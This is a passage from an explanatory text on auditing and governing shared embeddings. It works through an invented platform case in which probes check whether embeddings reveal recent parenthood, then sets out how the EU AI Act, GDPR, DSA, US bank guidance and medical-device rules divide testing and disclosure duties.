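In this invented example, a large online platform trains an encoder on what its users read and buy. Its advertising and fraud teams use the embeddings, and so does a separate company that runs a job site. An audit team reports to the platform's head of risk, who doesn't manage any of the teams that build or use the embeddings. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, cites a proposal to give conflicting responsibilities to different bodies, and this arrangement follows that proposal.

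The audit team surveys 40,000 volunteers, of whom 2,000 have had a child in the past year. A probe for recent parenthood scores 0.78 on people it wasn't trained on. With the volunteers' permission, each consumer then sends the audit team its task labels for the volunteers.

| | Advertising | Fraud detection | Job recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task label | Clicked on an advertisement for baby products | Committed fraud | Applied for a management job |
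| Rate among new parents | 60% | 1% | 30% |
| Rate among others | 10% | 1% | 40% |
| Imputation ceiling | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Conditional AUROC | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The probe's 0.78 is only slightly above the ceiling for advertising but far above the other two ceilings, so a verdict based on advertising alone would not apply to the job site.

Each consumer then tests its own head on vectors from which the embedding team has removed the direction linked to parenthood. The fraud team's scores stay within the margin it set in advance, and its false-alarm rates are the same for new parents and others. The advertising team's predictions for baby products get worse, as expected. With the original vectors, management posts make up 24% of the job site's recommendations for new parents and 32% for other people with similar experience, but the figure for new parents rises to 31% with the altered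 vectors. Removing random directions of the same variance has no such effect, so the job site's head is probably using parenthood.

The head of risk makes a separate decision for each consumer. The fraud team doesn't need the information about parenthood, and erasing it should barely affect fraud detection because the two are unrelated, so the team switches to vectors with that information erased. The advertising team may keep using the original vectors until the next review if the platform's lawyers confirm that this use is lawful.

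The job site must not have information about parenthood, but an MLP can still predict parenthood from the vectors erased for the site with TC-LEACE. The embedding team therefore stops sending vectors to the job site, which deletes those it already has. Instead, the embedding team runs a retrained head on the erased vectors and returns only the scores. The audit team probes the scores for parenthood, and the job site measures its recommendations again before launch.

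The platform writes these duties into its internal rules and its contract with the job site.

| Task | Responsible party | When |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the register of consumers, uses and versions | Embedding team | Before sending any vectors |
| Check the encoder's origins, look for triggers and replay served vectors | Embedding team | Every release, with a monthly replay |
| Run the panel and the probes, and calculate conditional AUROC | Audit team | Every new encoder or task |
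| Supply task labels for panel members | Advertising team, fraud team and job site | Within two weeks of a request |
| Supply altered vectors | Embedding team | With each test request |
| Test each head and measure errors by group | Advertising team, fraud team and job site, each for its own system | Before launch and after retraining |
| Repeat one consumer's test, chosen at random | Audit team | Every quarter |
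| Decide who may receive information about parenthood | Head of risk | Within a month of a finding |
| Record the decision, its reasons and its end date | Audit team | The same day |
| Give notice of a new encoder or vector format | Embedding team | 30 days ahead |
| Give notice of a new use, head or threshold | Advertising team, fraud team and job site | Before the change |
| Receive complaints and forward those that may involve the embedding | Advertising team, fraud team and job site | Within a week |
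| Retrieve the input and encoder version behind a complaint | Embedding team | Within a week of the audit team's request |
| Investigate the complaint and reply | Audit team, with the consumer concerned | Within a month |
| Suspend the supply to a consumer whose test results are overdue | Embedding team | On the deadline |

Suspension gives each consumer a reason to finish its tests. Without it, anyone who didn't check the list couldn't tell a missing result from a good one.

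Consumers have to give notice of a new use even when the encoder stays the same. If the job site later decides to use its scores to rank candidates for employers, the embedding team has no reason to send a notice or order a new test, because nothing has changed at the platform. The job site has to report the new use. The audit team then needs a different task label, such as whether an employer invited the person to an interview, to calculate a new ceiling and a new conditional AUROC.

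## What the law requires of each party

Few laws mention embeddings. The laws that are relevant regulate selling a model, using a system, handling personal data or showing advertisements, and organisations have to work out how they apply to a shared embedding. As of October 2026, none of the rules in this table requires anyone to train a probe. The closest requirements are two duties in the EU's AI Act that take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

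| Rules | Legal force | Who tests | Who discloses | If provider and consumer are one company | Duty to examine the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Binding since August 2025 | No set test, except for the most powerful models | The model's maker, to consumers and regulators | Can still apply to internal use | None |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | The consumer | The encoder's supplier, under a written agreement | The company owes every duty itself | Partial, covering bias and tampering |
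| EU data protection | Binding | Whoever decides why and how to process the data | The same party, to the people concerned | Usually one responsible party | None by name, but a risk assessment may need it |
| EU ban on sensitive advertising profiles | Binding since February 2024 | No set test, but the platform must comply | The platform, to its users | No difference | None |
| US bank guidance | Not enforceable | The bank | Nobody has to | Same review, by people independent of the developers | None |
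| Medical-device rules | Binding, with guidance on the details | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, to the regulator | The encoder is part of the manufacturer's own design work | None by name |

The AI Act uses "provider" for anyone who develops a model or system and markets it under their own name. A consumer that sells a hiring tool built on embeddings is therefore the legal provider of that tool.

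### Documents that come with a general-purpose model

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the maker of a general-purpose AI model to document it for the companies that build on it, and Annex XII lists what the documentation must contain. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the maker must tell these companies the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, input and output formats and integration requirements. It must also tell them the type and origin of the training data and how it selected and cleaned that data. The maker must provide this information without being asked.

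The list in Annex XII doesn't cover what someone could extract from the model's output. Evaluation results go into a separate file for regulators, which the EU's AI Office can ask to see. Suppose the maker of a general-purpose model finds that a probe can predict people's sex from its vectors. The result belongs in the regulators' file, but the maker could argue that Annex XII doesn't oblige it to tell developers who build on the model. A developer could reply that Article 53 also requires the documents to explain the model's limitations, and that leaking people's sex is a limitation.

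Makers of free and open-source models don't have to provide these documents unless the model is classed as posing systemic risk, a category for the most powerful models. They still have to publish a summary of the training data.

### Whether an encoder counts

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into many systems. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, generate speech, or turn text into images or video. An encoder that only returns vectors doesn't meet the second condition, however large it is.

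The rule has exceptions. A model that meets it is still outside the definition if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, and in exceptional cases a model can fall inside without meeting the rule if it is general enough. The guidelines give the example of a weather model trained with 10²⁴ operations, which falls outside because it can't generate the listed outputs and its tasks are narrow. An encoder can't generate those outputs either, but one that supports search, advertising and fraud detection isn't obviously narrow. The guidelines don't give an example of an encoder.

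The Act's introductory text is also less favourable to large encoders. Recital 98 treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a lot of data without human labels. It doesn't include generating content as a condition.

Whether an encoder counts as general-purpose depends largely on whether the encoder or the head performs the task. An encoder of click histories does nothing useful until somebody trains a head on it, so its maker has a good argument that it isn't general-purpose. The argument is weaker for CLIP, which can classify images without a head.

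Lawyers who have commented on the guidelines consider either outcome possible. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* describes the two criteria as a rebuttable presumption, and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that "significant generality" is still undefined. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the Act's meaning. But the Commission will follow them when it enforces the Act, so a provider of an ordinary vector-only encoder can reasonably treat the encoder as outside Article 53 and keep a record of its reasons.

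Some text encoders start out as large language models, which do count. A company that modifies such a model takes on the maker's duties only if the change is significant, which the guidelines define as using more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the company would have to use more than 10²⁴ on retraining. Turning a language model into an encoder normally takes far less. The original maker must still give its documents to the company, but the company doesn't have to give similar ones to its own consumers.

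A company that uses a general-purpose model only internally can still fall under Article 53. The guidelines treat the model as on the market if the company uses it for a process that is essential to a service for others or that affects people's rights in the EU. The company would still have to prepare the file for regulators, although documents for downstream companies make little sense when the model's only user is another team in the same legal entity.

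### The postponed duties for high-risk systems

The heaviest duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring, credit, education and many medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) lists the old and new dates.

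| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Documents for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged (2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then) |
| Fines for makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems for hiring, credit, education and similar uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

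Two of the postponed duties come close to requiring an audit of the embedding. Article 10 requires the maker of a high-risk system to examine its training data for biases that could lead to discrimination or harm fundamental rights. The Act defines training data as the data used to fit a system's parameters. When a consumer trains a head, that data consists of embeddings and labels, so the examination should cover the embeddings. This is an interpretation, and a consumer might argue that checking the raw records used to compute them is enough.

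Article 15 requires measures, "where appropriate", against attacks on training data and on pretrained components. A trigger planted in an encoder fits that description almost exactly. But the duty falls on the consumer, which usually doesn't have the weights it would need to scan for a trigger.

Article 25 partly closes this gap. In the version adopted in 2024, the maker of a high-risk system and any outside supplier of its components or services must have a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and help that the maker needs to comply with the Act. A consumer could use this agreement to demand a trigger scan, altered vectors for testing its head and notice of new encoder versions. The duty isn't limited to general-purpose models, so for most encoders it matters more than Article 53. It doesn't cover suppliers that publish components under a free and open-source licence,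 unless those components are general-purpose models.

Article 25 also covers changes of use. A lender that uses a system built for advertising to judge creditworthiness becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system. The original maker must then cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly ruled out such uses.

In the example, the job site probably has a high-risk system, because the Act's list includes targeted job advertisements. The platform would be its supplier and would need a written agreement with it. The platform's fraud and advertising systems are probably not high-risk. If the platform built the job recommender itself, it would have no outside supplier and need no agreement, but it would owe all the duties under Articles 10 and 15. A subsidiary is a separate legal person, so it is safer to write an agreement with it too.

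High-risk systems already on the market before the new dates don't have to comply until their design changes significantly. A new encoder usually requires a new head, and a consumer would have difficulty arguing that this change is insignificant. Replacing the encoder in 2028 could therefore bring an older hiring tool under the full rules.

### Permission to use sensitive labels

An auditor who wants to test for race or religion needs labels that EU law normally protects. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added to the AI Act, allows developers of AI systems and models, and users of AI systems, to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The article creates no obligation to look for bias in systems and models that aren't high-risk.

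Under these conditions, the holder of a shared panel's sensitive data must show that synthetic or anonymous data wouldn't work, and no other party may receive or see the sensitive data. A provider and a consumer can therefore comply if the consumer sends its task labels to whoever holds the sensitive labels, but not if the holder sends out the sensitive labels. The holder must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends, if that is sooner. A permanent panel that an auditor reuses for every encoder version doesn't fit this deletion requirement well and would probably need another legal basis, such as the volunteers' explicit consent.

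Article 4a covers only bias, so an auditor may not be able to rely on it to test whether a vector exposes someone's religion to a recipient if unequal treatment is not at issue.

### When an embedding is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A set of vectors may or may not still meet this definition after names are removed. The Court of Justice gave the most useful ruling on this question in *EDPS v SRB* (case C-413/23 P) on 4 September 2025.

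The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing EU banks, asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which didn't have the key to the codes. Several people complained that the Board hadn't told them about Deloitte. The Court made two points that matter for embeddings. First, coded data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key and not personal for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. Second, the duty to inform people depends on whether the organisation collecting the data can identify them, so the Board had to tell them about Deloitte even if Deloitte couldn't identify anyone.

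The case wasn't about embeddings, but its reasoning applies to them. A platform that stores vectors under user IDs holds personal data, and so do its advertising and fraud teams, because they belong to the same company. Whether an outside company that receives vectors without IDs also holds personal data depends on what else it has. A recipient that already had named recordings and access to the encoder would have a realistic means of identifying people, as in Tai's identity tests on EEGs, while one with no other data might not. Either way, the platform has to tell its users who receives the vectors.

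In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data, so organisations should check the current wording before relying on this distinction.

The GDPR puts most duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process the data. Companies in one group are normally separate controllers if each makes these decisions for itself. A controller must collect no more data than it needs and carry out an impact assessment before high-risk processing, such as large-scale use of health data. The GDPR doesn't mention probes, but it is hard to assess the risk of sharing a vector without knowing what a recipient can read from it. Conditional AUROCs would be good evidence in the assessment.

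### When an inferred trait is sensitive

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special categories of data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The categories are racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. Pregnancy counts as health data. Sex, age and having recently become a parent aren't on the list, although other laws may forbid discrimination based on them.

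In Case C-184/20, decided on 1 August 2022, the Court of Justice extended the prohibition to traits that someone could deduce. A Lithuanian law required certain people to declare their private interests, and the authorities published the declarations online with the names of spouses and partners. A reader could deduce a person's sexual orientation from a partner's name, so the Court held that publishing the name was processing of special-category data, even though the declaration did not state the person's orientation directly.

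Later judgments also took a broad view. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court held that it doesn't matter whether the information revealed is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated orders for pharmacy medicines as health data even though the customer might have been buying for someone else.

An embedding would then be special-category data if anyone could infer religion from it, even if nobody does. The opposing argument is that the inferences in these cases were easy. Anyone can draw a conclusion from a partner's name, but inferring religion from 256 numbers takes a trained probe and a labelled panel. The Court hasn't set a minimum accuracy for such inferences, and if a probe with an AUROC of 0.55 were enough, almost any record of what people read or buy would qualify as special-category data.

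The broad interpretation is more convincing when a provider's own probe identifies the trait well, because the provider then knows that the trait can be inferred. It is even stronger when a provider labels an SAE latent "pregnant" and stores each user's activation, because the provider has then made the inference itself. An audit can therefore add to a provider's legal duties. But ignorance is a poor defence, because the Court disregards the company's intention.

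### Advertising on online platforms

Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act (DSA) prohibits online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses special-category data. The ban has applied since 17 February 2024, and small companies are generally exempt. Unlike the GDPR, it has no exception for consent. The platform that shows the advertisement must comply, whether it built the encoder or bought it.

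The ban applies when a platform advertises prams to users because a profile marks them as pregnant, but not when it does so because the profile marks them as recent parents. A shared embedding is harder to classify because it may encode pregnancy among many other things, and the Act doesn't define "using". If deleting the information about pregnancy changes which advertisements people receive, the platform will find it difficult to deny using that information. If the advertisements stay the same, the platform has a reasonable defence, though a regulator could still argue that feeding the embedding into the ranker counts as using the information.

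Very large platforms, such as Facebook and YouTube, must also assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including risks from recommender systems, and pay for an independent audit. The Omnibus treats these assessments as the starting point for supervising AI systems embedded in those platforms. A regulator could ask about a shared encoder during this process, but the DSA doesn't specifically require a platform to probe one.

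### Models that US banks buy

From 2011, a supervisory letter called SR 11-7 told US banks to require evidence of development and testing from the vendors of their models. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced the letter and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance leaves out the instruction about vendors' evidence and acknowledges that vendors may withhold their code, data or methods. It still describes validating a purchased model as important, and says sound practice includes understanding the model's design and training data and comparing its outputs with real outcomes.

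The American guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other AI models. It therefore applies to an encoder that generates nothing, although such an encoder falls outside the EU's rule of thumb for general-purpose models. It also covers embeddings bought without the encoder, because its section on vendors includes purchased data.

The guidance advises banks to assess the combined risk from models that rely on the same data or methods, since one fault could affect several at once. A bank that uses one customer embedding for fraud, credit limits and marketing would therefore have a reason to test the embedding itself as well as the three models. The guidance also recommends that reviewers be independent enough to challenge the developers, which applies equally to encoders built inside the bank.

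The guidance is not enforceable. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act if poor management of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other two regulators, announced plans to ask for comments on banks' use of AI. Fair-lending law, however, is binding. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds including race, religion and sex, and requires them to give rejected applicants specific reasons. Both duties still apply when a lender buys the embedding from someone else.

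### Medical devices built on another firm's encoder

Medical-device regulators hold the manufacturer responsible for the whole product. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) quality regulation has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since 2 February 2026. Under this regulation, a manufacturer must evaluate its suppliers and check what it buys. Where applicable, it also needs a written agreement that the supplier will announce changes before making them. A company that builds a collapsed-lung detector on another firm's encoder should therefore hear about a new version in advance.

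The FDA's nonbinding guidance on off-the-shelf software assigns responsibility the same way. A manufacturer that uses such software gives up control over its development but is still responsible for the device's safety. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends reporting an AI device's performance by sex, age, race and clinical site. These figures could expose unequal errors, but neither document recommends probing the embedding. A manufacturer that trains the encoder itself has to document and test it as part of its own design instead of checking a supplier.

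The EU's Medical Device Regulation likewise requires the manufacturer to validate its software and manage the risks. Software that informs a diagnosis generally needs approval from an outside assessment body, and that requirement makes AI software of this kind high-risk under the AI Act from August 2028. Under the Omnibus, the European Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product laws already give equal protection, and it can then limit the AI Act's requirements, including those on bias, tampering and supplier agreements.

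A European hospital that builds a detector for its own patients can be exempt from most of the Medical Device Regulation if no equivalent product on the market meets its needs. The detector must still meet the relevant safety and performance requirements. The exemption ends if the hospital transfers the detector to another legal entity, even a partner hospital that uses the same encoder.
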